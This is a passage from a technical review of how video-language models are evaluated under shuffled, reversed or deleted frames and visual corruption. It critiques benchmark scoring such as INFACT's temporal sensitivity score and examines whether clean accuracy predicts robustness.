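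They conclude that the second prompt made the video "causally inert", but the two prompts differ in more than assertiveness. A question about a given list allows fewer possible first words than an open question, so the probabilities have less room to differ. Strong text evidence also hides the influence of the video. In the Bayesian model, visual evidence that lowers s_J by 1.17 reduces the probability of the text's answer from 50% to 24% if the sources are otherwise balanced. If the text had already raised that probability to 98%, the same visual evidence would reduce it only to 94%. A model could therefore give the video the same weight as before and still produce near-identical outputs.

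To find out where the evidence gets lost, Sethuraman and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one set to distinguish forward from backward playback and another to distinguish zooming in, zooming out, panning left and panning right.

| Stage of the model | Playback direction (chance 50%) | Camera movement (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 73.1% | 39.3% |
| Projector | 71.3% | 37.8% |
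| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2% | 36.1% |
| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9% | 37.4% |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4% | 32.8% |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0% | 34.2% |

Probes can recover playback direction fairly easily at first, but their accuracy falls to about chance between layers 9 and 18. Sethuraman and colleagues infer that expectations about how events normally unfold override the information about direction. The probes don't establish that cause. In the language model, they were also applied only to the last visual token, so the information may have moved to other tokens, such as those of the question. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that visual information is spread over many tokens in the image models they tested, so its absence from one token is weak evidence that it has disappeared.

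For camera movement, the team concludes that the encoder never captured enough of the signal. The encoder's score of 39.3% is low, but with 320 test clips it is about five standard errors above chance, so there is a weak signal. The method may also have hidden some of it, because the team averaged the encoder's features over each frame, as Chandhok and colleagues did in their test of spatial relations. In many of the artificial pans, whatever leaves the frame on one side comes back on the other, so only the position of the content changes, and averaging over positions removes most of that difference. A probe that kept the positions would be a fairer test of whether the encoder registers the movement.

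The test with partly hidden frames doesn't fit either category well. Gemini's score of 8% is from a version with a "cannot determine" option, and without that option it scored 40%. A simpler control cut pictures into quarters and showed them one after another or together in a grid. Gemini scored 40% with the sequence and 76% with the grid, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4% and 48%. Both versions contained the same quarters, so the models could register much of what was in them but often failed to combine them across frames.

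## Shuffled, reversed and missing frames

Temporal interventions test whether a model's answer depends on the order of the frames or on the presence of a particular event. Each operator destroys something different:

| Operator | What it destroys | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | The order of events and the continuity of motion | Every picture |
| Reversal | The direction of motion and the order of events | Every picture and smooth motion |
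| Deletion | The event, if the tester removes the right frames | The order of the remaining frames |

Shuffling may also degrade the images themselves. Qwen3-VL packs every two frames into one set of visual tokens, so after a shuffle, one set can mix the start of a clip with its end. That might change an answer even if the model doesn't use frame order. Reversal avoids this problem because neighboring frames stay together. If testers move the written timestamps along with the frames, a model like Qwen3-VL could use them to work out the original order.

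### Reversals with a known answer

One of INFACT's questions asks which way a wheel is turning. If the wheel turns clockwise, it turns counter-clockwise in the reversed clip, which is also one of the options. A tester can therefore require the answer "counter-clockwise" for the reversed clip, whereas INFACT accepts any changed answer. Random guessing passes the stricter test 25% of the time and INFACT's test 75% of the time. The stricter test wouldn't work for this question with shuffled frames, because they don't show the wheel turning in either direction.

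The question's other two options are "no rotation" and "counter-clockwise then clockwise", and reversal changes neither. A still wheel stays still, and a wheel that turns counter-clockwise then clockwise appears to do the same in reverse, because the clip now starts with the clockwise turn played backwards, which looks counter-clockwise. If INFACT's order-dependent subset includes such clips, it penalizes models for a correct answer. Yang and colleagues had people check the label-preserving operators but not this one, so nobody knows what score a careful viewer would get.

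Testers can also rearrange whole events in a video and still know the correct order. In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) rearranged the steps in instructional videos of three to six steps each, then asked three models from 2024 to put a list of the steps in the order shown. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4o got the full order right for 40.8% of the original videos and 2.1% of the rearranged ones. When it got the original video right but the rearranged version wrong, it gave the original order 80% of the time. Across all three models and both datasets, that figure ranged from 78% to 93%.

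GPT-4o's temporal sensitivity in these results depends heavily on how it is scored. It would be 20–24% under INFACT's formula, because the model changed that share of its correct answers, but at most 5% if the score required answers to match the new order.

GPT-4o could follow the order of events in other videos. Ahn and colleagues also joined unrelated clips of human actions into montages, where knowing how events usually unfold doesn't help. GPT-4o listed all four actions in the right order in 80% of these montages, compared with 85% for people. With eight actions, GPT-4o scored 52% and people 80%. Unrelated actions are easier to tell apart than the steps of one recipe, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that in the rearranged videos, GPT-4o often relied on the order it expected even though it was able to register the actual one.

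### Insensitive models and insensitive questions

If shuffling the frames doesn't change a model's answer, the model may have ignored their order, or the question may not depend on it, as with a question about the color of a car.

Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, sorted the questions of seven benchmarks with a procedure called VBenchComp. It uses the answers of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro:

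1. If both models answer correctly without the video, the question is answerable from text.
2. If both answer correctly with the frames in order and after each of two shuffles, the question is "semantic", meaning that it needs the pictures but not their order.
3. If either model answers correctly with the frames in order but fails after shuffling, the question is "temporal".
4. All remaining questions go into a group called "others".

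| Benchmark | Text | Semantic | Temporal | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 35% | 38% | 9% | 19% |
| EgoSchema | 27% | 36% | 9% | 28% |
| Video-MME | 31% | 30% | 14% | 25% |
| PerceptionTest | 19% | 33% | 16% | 32% |
| LongVideoBench | 27% | 23% | 18% | 32% |
| MLVU | 29% | 30% | 18% | 24% |
| LVBench | 9% | 21% | 23% | 47% |

Even the small temporal shares are probably too high, because guessing produces the same pattern. Suppose neither model knows the answer to a four-option question and both guess afresh each time. A given model has a 1/4 × 15/16 chance, or about 23%, of being right at first and then wrong after at least one shuffle. The chance that this happens to at least one of the two models is 41%. Real guesses vary less, but the results are consistent with guessing inflating the temporal shares. Benchmarks with more questions in the "others" group, which contains the hardest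 ones, also tend to have more "temporal" questions (a correlation of 0.79 across the seven).

The sorting can also err in the other direction, by classifying a question that depends on order as semantic. This happens if both models guess the order of events from prior knowledge and so answer correctly before and after shuffling. Testing more models on the temporal group with shuffled frames would show whether its questions depend on order for models not used to select them.

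Comparisons between models are fragile when they rest on few questions. Feng and colleagues conclude from EgoSchema's temporal questions that Qwen2-VL-7B has a weaker understanding of time than LLaVA-Video-7B. Qwen2-VL-7B scores 37.8% and LLaVA-Video-7B scores 46.7%, a difference of only four correct answers on 45 questions.

### The temporal divergence score

An answer can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of it. Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, therefore compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the options when a clip plays forwards and backwards. For question i with K options, forward probabilities p and reversed probabilities p̃, the temporal divergence score is the KL divergence between them:

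$$\mathrm{TDS}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{i,k}\,\ln\frac{p_{i,k}}{\tilde{p}_{i,k}}.$$

Suppose a model assigns the right option a probability of 70% when the clip plays forwards and splits the rest evenly among three others. If reversing the clip lowers the 70% to 40%, with the rest still split evenly, the score is 0.18, even though the model's answer stays the same because the right option is still the most likely. If reversal moves the 70% to another option, the score is 1.17.

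Xue and colleagues averaged the score over three open models on eight benchmarks, after discarding questions that the models answered better with the frames reversed. The table shows these averages and the accuracy of one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, always measured against the original answer.

| Benchmark | Average score | Forward | Reversed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITATECS | 0.04 | 83.0% | 81.3% | 81.5% |
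| TemporalBench, short clips | 0.06 | 68.4% | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| NExT-QA | 0.07 | 81.5% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| PerceptionTest | 0.08 | 68.8% | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| Video-MME, short clips | 0.11 | 72.3% | 71.0% | 69.6% |
| Vinoground, choosing the video | 0.21 | 56.0% | 53.4% | 48.6% |
| Vinoground, choosing the caption | 0.41 | 61.1% | 38.7% | 49.5% |
| TempCompass | 0.46 | 73.9% | 57.2% | 65.2% |
| TVBench | 0.55 | 54.7% | 33.7% | 42.3% |

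TVBench, TempCompass and the caption half of Vinoground are clearly sensitive to direction. Despite their names, VITATECS and TemporalBench are not, at least for these models.

In the caption half of Vinoground, the model chooses between two captions, so guessing would score about 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores almost exactly that with shuffled frames. With reversed frames it falls to 39%, picking the other caption more often than chance would explain, so it must have followed the direction of at least some clips.

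The score has the same weakness as VBenchComp, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge. A question that depends on order gets a low score if all three models are insensitive to order. The researchers checked 50 of the high-scoring questions by hand and agreed with the selection in 44 cases, but this check can't show how many order-dependent questions the score missed.

Another way to show that a task depends on frame order is to find a system that does worse without it. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, shuffled the frames of short clips of facial expressions. They used the F1 score, which combines how many cases of each emotion a system finds with how often it is right when it names that emotion. Two specialist classifiers lost 15–16% of their F1 score, while the change for eight vision-language models ranged from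 a 9% loss to a 2% gain.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the vision-language models treat a video as an unordered set of frames. The results fit this conclusion, but the specialists' lower scores on shuffled clips don't prove that the task requires order. The specialists had trained only on ordered clips, so they may have done worse on shuffled ones simply because those were unfamiliar. On one of the two datasets, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher F1 score on shuffled clips (0.578) than either specialist had on ordered ones (0.565 and 0.573). Evidently, a model can match the specialists on that dataset without using frame order.

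### INFACT's temporal scores

INFACT tests newer models, including two proprietary ones. The table shows temporal sensitivity scores for six of its 14 models.

| Model | Faithfulness, shuffled | Faithfulness, reversed | Factuality, shuffled | Factuality, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.581 | 0.492 | 0.741 | 0.696 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.355 | 0.281 | 0.391 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.248 | 0.289 | 0.231 | 0.254 |
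| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.224 | 0.189 | 0.339 | 0.334 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.171 | 0.241 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PLLaVA-13B | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Averaged over the two operators, Gemini 3 Flash scores 0.537 on faithfulness and 0.719 on factuality, and GPT-5.1 scores 0.318 and 0.402. The best open model on faithfulness is Qwen3-VL-32B, at 0.269. So most models keep most of their answers when the order changes. Some of the answer changes are unrelated to order. In Yang and colleagues' control experiment, subtracting the changes on questions that don't depend on order leaves seven open models with scores of only 8 to 19 points.

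Eight open models score exactly zero on factuality with both operators. Yang and colleagues call this "temporal inertia" and attribute it to reliance on static cues. The same models score between 0.012 and 0.206 on faithfulness, so they do change some answers when the frame order changes. The questions probably explain the zeros.

### Why a zero may only mean "yes"

INFACT's order-dependent factuality questions are yes-or-no procedural questions about whether the steps of a task appear in a logical order. Clips whose correct answer is "no" already have shuffled steps, and the temporal test then shuffles or reverses their frames.

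A procedure that was already out of order is still out of order after another shuffle, so "no" is still correct. INFACT nevertheless counts an unchanged "no" as a failure. If half of the clips start in the right order and half don't, four imaginary models would score as follows:

| Model | Clips in the right order | Clips with shuffled steps | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | Right, then keeps "yes" | Wrong, so not counted | 0 |
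| Always says "no" | Wrong, so not counted | Right, then keeps "no" | 0 |
| Judges every order correctly | Right, then switches to "no" | Right, then keeps "no" | 0.5 |
| Guesses afresh each time | Changes half of its correct answers | Changes half of its correct answers | 0.5 |

The score therefore does not distinguish perfect judgment from coin tossing. If all the clips in the subset started in the right order, a perfect model would score 1, but a model that always said "yes" would still score 0. Yang and colleagues do not publish the mix of clips or separate accuracies for "yes" and "no". Gemini scored 0.719, which is above the 0.5 that a perfect model would get on an even mix. Either its correct answers came mostly from clips in the right order, or it wrongly changed some "no" answers to "yes".

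If a clip shows a two-step procedure with its steps swapped, reversing it puts the steps back in the right order but makes each step run backwards. It is debatable whether the resulting sequence is logical.

The simplest explanation for eight scores of exactly zero is that the models always gave the same answer, a behavior also found in other tests. When Xue and colleagues asked which of two segments played in reverse, all eight open models they tested scored exactly 50.0% on one set of videos because they gave the same answer whatever the video showed. The correct answers in that test were evenly balanced, so this behavior produced chance accuracy, whereas INFACT's scoring makes it look like a finding about how models handle time.

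A fairer score would subtract the share of "yes" answers on out-of-order clips from the share on correctly ordered ones. Both constant models and the guessing model would score 0, and the perfect model would score 1. A score of 0 would still be ambiguous, because a model can detect the order and answer "yes" anyway.

In *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B about the same pairs of events in three ways. It did best when asked which event came first (64%) and almost as well when choosing between two claims with opposite orders (62%). When it had to accept or reject each claim separately, its scores barely distinguished true claims from false ones (52%). In all three formats, it was more than 90% accurate at telling events that had happened from events that hadn't.

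To see what goes wrong, they looked at how strongly the model favors "yes" over "no", measured as the difference s between the scores it assigns to the two words. For a claim in the right order (s⁺) and the same claim reordered (s⁻), they define

$$b = \frac{s^+ + s^-}{2}, \qquad \delta = s^+ - s^-.$$

δ measures how strongly the model favors the right order, and b measures its overall tendency to output "yes" for this video. With s⁺ = 5 and s⁻ = 3, the model favors the right order by 2 but outputs "yes" for both claims. Across videos, b varied about twice as much as δ, so b often outweighed the evidence about order.

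This bears on INFACT's zeros because Choi and colleagues also tested InternVL3.5-8B, one of the eight models. They measured how often a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen reordered one, where chance would give 50%. InternVL3.5-8B reached 58% on everyday videos, 74% on household actions and 93% on computer-generated collisions. The wording alone can't explain these scores, because the base model reached only 53–56% without the video. Their test reorders the claims while INFACT's reorders the frames, but a model that couldn't detect order at all would fail both. At least for InternVL3.5-8B, then, the zero on INFACT does not mean that the model can't detect order.

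### Removing the event

Deleting the frames that show an event tests whether a model used the event at all. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 questions about events so brief that a model can easily miss them, such as a ball changing direction or an element flashing on a computer screen. In a sample of 300 questions, 88% of the decisive events lasted no more than a second. People answered 84% of the questions correctly, while the best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% correctly.

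The frames were shuffled for all 1,000 questions. For the sample of 300, the frames showing the decisive events were removed. The table shows overall accuracy.

| Model | Ordered (1,000) | Shuffled | Ordered (300) | Event removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.3% | 19.4% | 30.7% | 15.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.4% | 19.2% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 17.8% | 15.4% | 20.7% | 13.0% |

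In *Moment-Video*, shuffling the frames lowers accuracy by 2.4 to 7.9 points, and removing the event lowers it by 7.7 to 15.0. These are large relative losses because the models start from low scores. Qwen loses 29% of its accuracy when frames are shuffled and 49% when the event is removed. These models are much more sensitive to frame order than the models from 2024 that Feng and colleagues found to be indifferent to it, although *Moment-Video*'s questions also depend much more on individual moments.

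Shuffling frames makes almost no difference on questions about whether something happened, because the event is still visible somewhere. On counting questions, it cuts Qwen's accuracy from 21.4% to 11.0% and Gemma's from 17.2% to 8.1%. Counting repeated actions requires identifying where one ends and the next begins, and shuffled frames no longer show this. Deleting frames lowers accuracy on all four types of question.

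The models still answer 13–16% of the questions correctly when the frames showing the event are removed. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions explain little of this, because a model must pick the right option under every ordering of the options. With four options and four orderings, blind guessing would succeed about 0.4% of the time. But many questions are open-ended, and a model asked to count something can often guess correctly when the number is small. Removing the same number of frames from elsewhere in the clip would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from losing the event and how much from the gap in the video.

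Other tests check whether models can detect the damage. MVTamperBench does this by dropping, repeating, masking, rotating or replacing parts of a clip. Detecting damage is a separate skill from answering correctly despite it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected only 3% of the temporal disturbances in REVEAL, yet it changed about 24% of its order-dependent answers in INFACT.

### Stability under disorder as a virtue

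Benchmarks differ on whether an unchanged answer is a fault. *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes altered frame order and missing frames in its tests of robustness, which it defines as accurate and stable understanding of disturbed input. In its ranking of 23 models for this kind of robustness, ShareGPT4Video-8B comes 2nd and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 21st. INFACT puts the two in the opposite order, with sensitivity scores of 0.098 and 0 for ShareGPT4Video-8B and 0.244 and 0.237 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

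Both approaches can be right, but for different questions. After the frames are shuffled, a reliable model should still identify the car's color, but should no longer give a confident answer about which way it was driving. A benchmark that mixes the two kinds of question and rewards stability on all of them will favor models that ignore frame order.

The temporal robustness ranking by Wang and colleagues shows signs of this. They also rank the models on how well they perceive and reason about video, and this ranking has a correlation of about −0.7 with the robustness ranking. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is 1st for perception, while Oryx-34B is 1st for temporal robustness but 20th for perception. Some models may also rank high for robustness simply because they understood little of the original video, so their performance could not fall much when the frames were out of order.

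### Position encoding and frame count

Position encoding numbers each token to mark its place in a language model's input. The Qwen models use separate numbers for time, height and width. Yang and colleagues suggest this may explain why the four Qwen models have relatively high temporal sensitivity for open models.

The evidence for this is thin. On faithfulness questions, InternVL3.5-8B scores 0.206, almost the same as Qwen3-VL-8B's 0.207. The Qwen models clearly stand out only on factuality, where every other open model scores zero, and a habit of answering "yes" could explain that difference. The model families also differ in training data. A better test would train two versions of one model that differ only in position encoding.

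Too few frames could also cause failures, because a model can't follow an event that happens between two frames. A wheel that makes three quarters of a clockwise turn between frames looks as if it had made a quarter turn counterclockwise. But adding frames doesn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues found no consistent rise in temporal sensitivity between 8 and 32 frames. On *Moment-Video*, going from one to five frames per second raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 26.9% to 38.3%, while Qwen3.5-27B gained less than a point. Rates above five frames per second didn't improve Gemini's accuracy further.

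In the emotion study, two models did better at five frames per second than at one, but at the highest rates they did worse than at one frame per second. Agarwal and colleagues think that many near-identical frames dilute the model's attention. They had the model describe the movement between widely spaced frames and added these descriptions to its input, which raised Qwen2.5-VL's F1 score from 0.245 to 0.273 on one dataset and from 0.455 to 0.482 on the other.

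Missing frames don't explain most of the errors open models make on *Moment-Video*. Two people reviewed a sample of 300 questions to check whether the frames each model received at eight frames per second were enough to answer them. They judged the frames sufficient for 278 to 291 questions, depending on the model, but the models answered only 21–32% of those correctly.

### Training models to notice order

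If models receive enough frames but don't use their order, training might help. Xue and colleagues developed a method called ArrowRL, which rewards a model for describing a clip differently from its reversed version. The model writes eight answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for an answer o is

$$r = \mathrm{Sim}(o, o^*) + \alpha\,[1 - \mathrm{Sim}(o, \tilde{o})],$$

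where o\* is the reference answer, õ is the model's answer to the reversed clip, and Sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. For open answers, another language model judges the similarity.

In one example, a hand puts cheese on a board, and the model describes the reversed clip as someone picking the cheese up. A vague answer saying the hands are "arranging" cheese scores 0.6 for being different, while an answer that says "placing" scores 0.8.

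Some clips look much the same played forwards or backwards, so the model shouldn't give different answers for the two directions. Xue and colleagues therefore set α to zero when the answer to the reversed clip is close to the reference answer, and to 0.5 otherwise. For the wheel that turns one way and then back, a correct answer to the reversed clip would remove the extra reward.

The table shows accuracy before and after this training.

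| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Which segment plays in reverse (UCF101) | 51.6% → 54.8% | 51.6% → 72.6% |
| Questions with high divergence scores | 49.6% → 58.8% | 44.3% → 51.1% |
| TempCompass | 73.8% → 75.5% | 72.3% → 74.8% |
| TVBench | 54.7% → 56.2% | 48.6% → 51.5% |
| Vinoground, whole group right | 16.4% → 27.2% | 14.4% → 20.0% |

The gains on TempCompass and TVBench are modest, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed close to chance at recognizing reversed playback even though it was trained on that task. The extra reward for differing answers does seem to matter. On the researchers' own benchmark, the full method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average from 56.2% to 60.7%. The average was 55.6% without the reward and 58.3% when the reward was never switched off.

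ArrowRL has the opposite aim to the robustness training on PVRBench, which rewards a model for keeping its answer when the frames are shuffled. A developer who used both on the same questions would reward the model for contradictory behavior.

Choi and colleagues developed a training method to address the tendency to say "yes". The model describes three segments of a video, software joins the descriptions in the right order and in wrong ones, and training widens the gap δ between the two. This requires no human labeling because the order of the segments is already known. Qwen3-VL-8B's average score for telling true claims from reordered ones rose from 71.7% to 79.0% across three datasets, but the gain was only 1.9 points when the team compared only claims about the same video. The model's general tendency to say "yes" varied more between videos after training than before. But its preference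 for the right order grew faster than this variation, so the variation obscured it less.

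## How far clean accuracy predicts performance under perturbation

People choosing a model usually have its clean score but no perturbation results. In INFACT's abstract, Yang and colleagues warn that higher clean accuracy "does not reliably translate to higher reliability". Yet across their 14 models, they report a correlation of 0.978 between clean accuracy and the overall reliability score, with both measures averaged over the faithfulness and factuality questions.

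### What lies behind the correlation

In the published tables, clean accuracy and reliability have a correlation of 0.94 across the 12 open models alone. This excludes GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are far ahead of the rest on both measures and could make the correlation look strong by themselves. Among the open models, 10 more points of clean accuracy go with about 7 more points of reliability, and no model's rank differs by more than two places between the two measures. Qwen3-VL-32B is first on both, so choosing the most accurate open model also gives the best overall score.

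The separate parts of the score are much harder to predict. The intervals below are rough because several of the 12 models belong to the same families.

| Measure, 12 open models | Correlation with clean accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.94 | 0.80 to 0.98 |
| Temporal sensitivity | 0.78 | 0.37 to 0.94 |
| Resist rate, evidence corruption | 0.55 | −0.03 to 0.85 |
| Resist rate, visual degradation | 0.43 | −0.19 to 0.80 |

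Temporal sensitivity varies about three times as much between these models as either resist rate does, so it accounts for about 70% of the average's correlation with clean accuracy. The 0.94 correlation therefore arises mostly because more accurate open models change more of their answers when the frames are reordered. INFACT's flawed yes-or-no questions don't explain this, since the correlation is 0.80 on the faithfulness questions alone. There is only weak evidence that clean accuracy predicts an open model's stability under blur, noise or false captions.

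The reliability score doesn't include clean accuracy, but lucky guesses on the clean clips still link the two. Under the earlier guessing formula, resist rates rise with clean accuracy even if the perturbation does no harm. If guessing were the only factor, all the models would lie on one smooth curve, and the correlation would be close to 1 even if they were all equally robust.

The open models don't follow that curve, though. If models guessed afresh among four options, resist rates would rise by about 11 points for every 10 points of clean accuracy, but they rise by three or four. Guessing would also make temporal sensitivity fall as accuracy rises, because a more accurate model has fewer lucky guesses to lose. Sensitivity rises with accuracy, so guessing can't be the main reason for the 0.94.

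A correlation also doesn't measure how reliable the models are, because subtracting 0.3 from every model's score would leave the correlation unchanged. Even Qwen3-VL-32B keeps about three quarters of its order-dependent answers when the frames are shuffled or reversed.

### Models with the same clean score

Pairs of models with nearly equal clean accuracy show what the overall score hides.

| Questions | Model | Clean accuracy | Resist rate, degradation | Resist rate, corruption | Temporal sensitivity | Overall |
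|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.531 | 0.724 | 0.754 | 0.244 | 0.574 |
| Faithfulness | NVILA-8B | 0.533 | 0.820 | 0.812 | 0.136 | 0.589 |
| Faithfulness | Tarsier-34B | 0.568 | 0.739 | 0.796 | 0.183 | 0.573 |
| Faithfulness | InternVL3-8B | 0.576 | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.191 | 0.615 |
| Factuality | InternVL3.5-8B | 0.498 | 0.871 | 0.783 | 0.000 | 0.551 |
| Factuality | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.503 | 0.787 | 0.738 | 0.237 | 0.587 |

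Qwen2.5-VL-7B and NVILA-8B score about the same on clean clips, and their overall reliability differs by only 1.5 points. But NVILA-8B is much steadier when the picture is degraded, especially by motion blur. It answers about 43% of faithfulness questions correctly both with and without blur, compared with 34% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the higher temporal sensitivity, which might mean that it follows the order of events better or that its answers change more easily in general. A control experiment suggests that its answers don't change easily in general, because the same reordering changed only 4.5% of its answers to questions that don't depend on order. Without that control, the model would look easily disturbed, since it abandons 28% of its correct answers under visual degradation, where it should keep them, and 24% when the order changes. Yang and colleagues don't report the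 control for NVILA-8B.

The factuality pair is less informative than it looks because InternVL3.5-8B's sensitivity of zero may only mean that it always answers "yes" to the procedural questions. The model's advantage under degradation doesn't have this problem, but part of that advantage comes from the doubtful compression results.

Models with the same clean accuracy on still images can also lose different amounts when the images are perturbed. In the study by Saxena and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B both score 88.4% on clean MMBench pictures, but their largest losses are 26.3 and 33.9 points, respectively. Both figures probably come from the results for enlarged pictures, which are doubtful.

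On MMMU-Pro, Gemma-3-12B and Molmo2-4B have similar clean scores (33.0% and 31.8%), but Gemma loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy in 36 of the 133 settings and Molmo2 in only five. Some of this difference may well be due to luck, because Saxena and colleagues compare all 133 settings with a single clean run. If luck raised Gemma's score in that run by a point or two, every one of its losses would look that much larger. This would help explain why Gemma loses more than a point under 71% of the corruptions even at low severity.

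Models with similar scores on standard benchmarks can also perform differently under perturbation because of how they were trained. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compares training methods using geometry diagrams, changing each diagram's structure but not its image quality. Supervised fine-tuning on images and text led to a sharp drop in accuracy on the changed diagrams. Reinforcement learning made models' answers to different versions of the same diagram more consistent.

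### Effective robustness

If accurate models usually do better on damaged input, a fair question about any one model is whether it does better than its clean score would predict. Taori and colleagues introduced a measure of this for image classifiers in 2020, called effective robustness. The tester fits a curve β to many models' results, which gives the expected accuracy after the perturbation for each level of clean accuracy. A model f's effective robustness is its distance above or below that curve:

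$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{pert}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}(f)\big).$$

The results that Sui and colleagues published for Bench-C are well suited to this calculation, because they include both accuracies for 13 models. Clean and corrupted accuracy have a correlation of 0.99, and a straight line fits them well:

$$\beta(a) \approx 0.041 + 0.782\,a.$$

The slope is below 1, so a model with 10 more points of clean accuracy tends to have about 8 more points on corrupted pictures. More accurate models therefore do better on corrupted pictures but also lose more points to corruption, with a correlation of 0.88 between clean accuracy and points lost. The table shows four of the models, with accuracy in percent and the other columns in points.

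| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Lost | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7 | 55.2 | 11.5 | −1.1 |
| SAIL-VL-1.6 | 58.0 | 51.7 | 6.3 | +2.2 |
| Idefics3 | 56.1 | 46.7 | 9.4 | −1.3 |
| Falcon2-VLM | 44.1 | 40.1 | 4.0 | +1.5 |

Falcon2-VLM is the most robust of the 13 models by points lost, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B the least, but Falcon2-VLM is still 15 points less accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on corrupted pictures. Effective robustness compares each model's loss with the loss predicted from its clean accuracy. SAIL-VL-1.6 ranks first on this measure because it loses 6.3 points, against a predicted 8.5. Idefics3, which has almost the same clean accuracy as SAIL-VL-1.6, loses 9.4.

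Most of these distances from the line are small. Because Bench-C has 849 questions, a distance of about one point is probably within the margin of error. A model's effective robustness also depends on which models the tester used to fit the line, so it can rise or fall when the tester adds others.

If the questions have four options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses about 28% of its accuracy above chance, and Emu3-Chat, the weakest model on clean pictures, loses about 40%. By this measure, the more accurate models look slightly more robust overall.

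INFACT doesn't report accuracy on altered clips, but a similar line can be fitted to the open models' resist rates. Under visual degradation, InternVL3.5-8B is about three points above what its clean accuracy predicts, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B is about five points below. On the overall reliability score, InternVL3.5-8B is two points below the line and Qwen2.5-VL-7B is almost exactly on it. So a model can have positive effective robustness to one perturbation and negative effective robustness to a mixture of several.

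### When the questions change as well

INFACT and Bench-C use the same questions for the clean and altered versions, which favors a high correlation between clean and altered accuracy. In use, a model will also face different questions. Research on image classifiers found that accuracy on familiar data closely predicts accuracy on new data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. *Ranked from Within* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this holds for multimodal models, using nine benchmarks of questions about images.

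Model rankings on one benchmark had an average rank correlation of only 0.60 with rankings on another. The average was 0.73 when the target benchmark was AI2D, a set of science diagrams, and 0.30 when it was OCRVQA, which tests reading text in pictures. Similar question texts mattered more than similar pictures in making two benchmarks' rankings alike. A small sample of questions from the target benchmark often predicted its full ranking better than another benchmark did. With 50 labeled questions, the correlation with the full ranking was 0.89 to 0.98 on three benchmarks, but 0.35 on MMMU, which covers many college subjects.

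Clean accuracy can fail completely as a predictor when the new questions are designed to mislead. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) tested whether open models could tell if particular objects were present in photographs. Some questions were about random objects, and others were about objects that the scene suggests, such as a remote control in a living room that doesn't contain one. Across 18 models, the rank correlation between the error rate on random objects and the rate of wrongly reporting suggested objects was −0.15.

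Part of this mismatch arises because the two rankings count different errors. The first counts both wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers, while the second counts only wrong "yes" answers. A model that tends to answer "no" therefore does well on the second, whatever the image shows.

Mohammad and Younis measured how much each model relies on the surrounding scene to judge whether an object is present. They erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether the object was there. Each model's reliance score was its error rate on this question minus its error rate for an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. The score predicted which models would report absent objects in unedited photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation was still 0.77 after a correction for each model's general tendency to answer "yes".

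For a single misleading cue, their prediction of a model's error on new data is

$$\hat{E} = E_0 + R\,d,$$

where E₀ is its error on ordinary questions, R is its reliance on the cue and d is the share of new questions on which the cue misleads. Suppose one model has an ordinary error of 8% and a reliance of 30 points, and another has 12% and 10 points. The first is better as long as fewer than a fifth of the questions mislead, and beyond that the second is better. No single ranking would be right for both situations.

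Mohammad and Younis tested this on new photographs from two collections, using questions of which 80% were misleading. They chose the model before the test. The model with the lowest ordinary error was wrong 30.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the one selected using their formula. On a third collection, COCO, the formula brought no clear gain because most models answered the misleading questions correctly regardless.

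The method needs 650 to 1,200 labeled examples from the new collection to estimate how often the cue misleads. A much simpler rule did equally well on the original misleading questions from the first two collections. It picks the model with the fewest false "yes" answers on the hardest part of POPE, a standard test of whether models report objects that aren't there. Over a wider range of test sets, the rule's choice averaged 4.4 points behind the best model, while the method's choice averaged 2.2 points behind. A conventional benchmark can apparently predict failures well if its questions contain the same misleading cue as the intended use. GRAPE-Bench's reversals between simulated and real driving footage are a reason not to assume that they do.

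### High scores on medical exams

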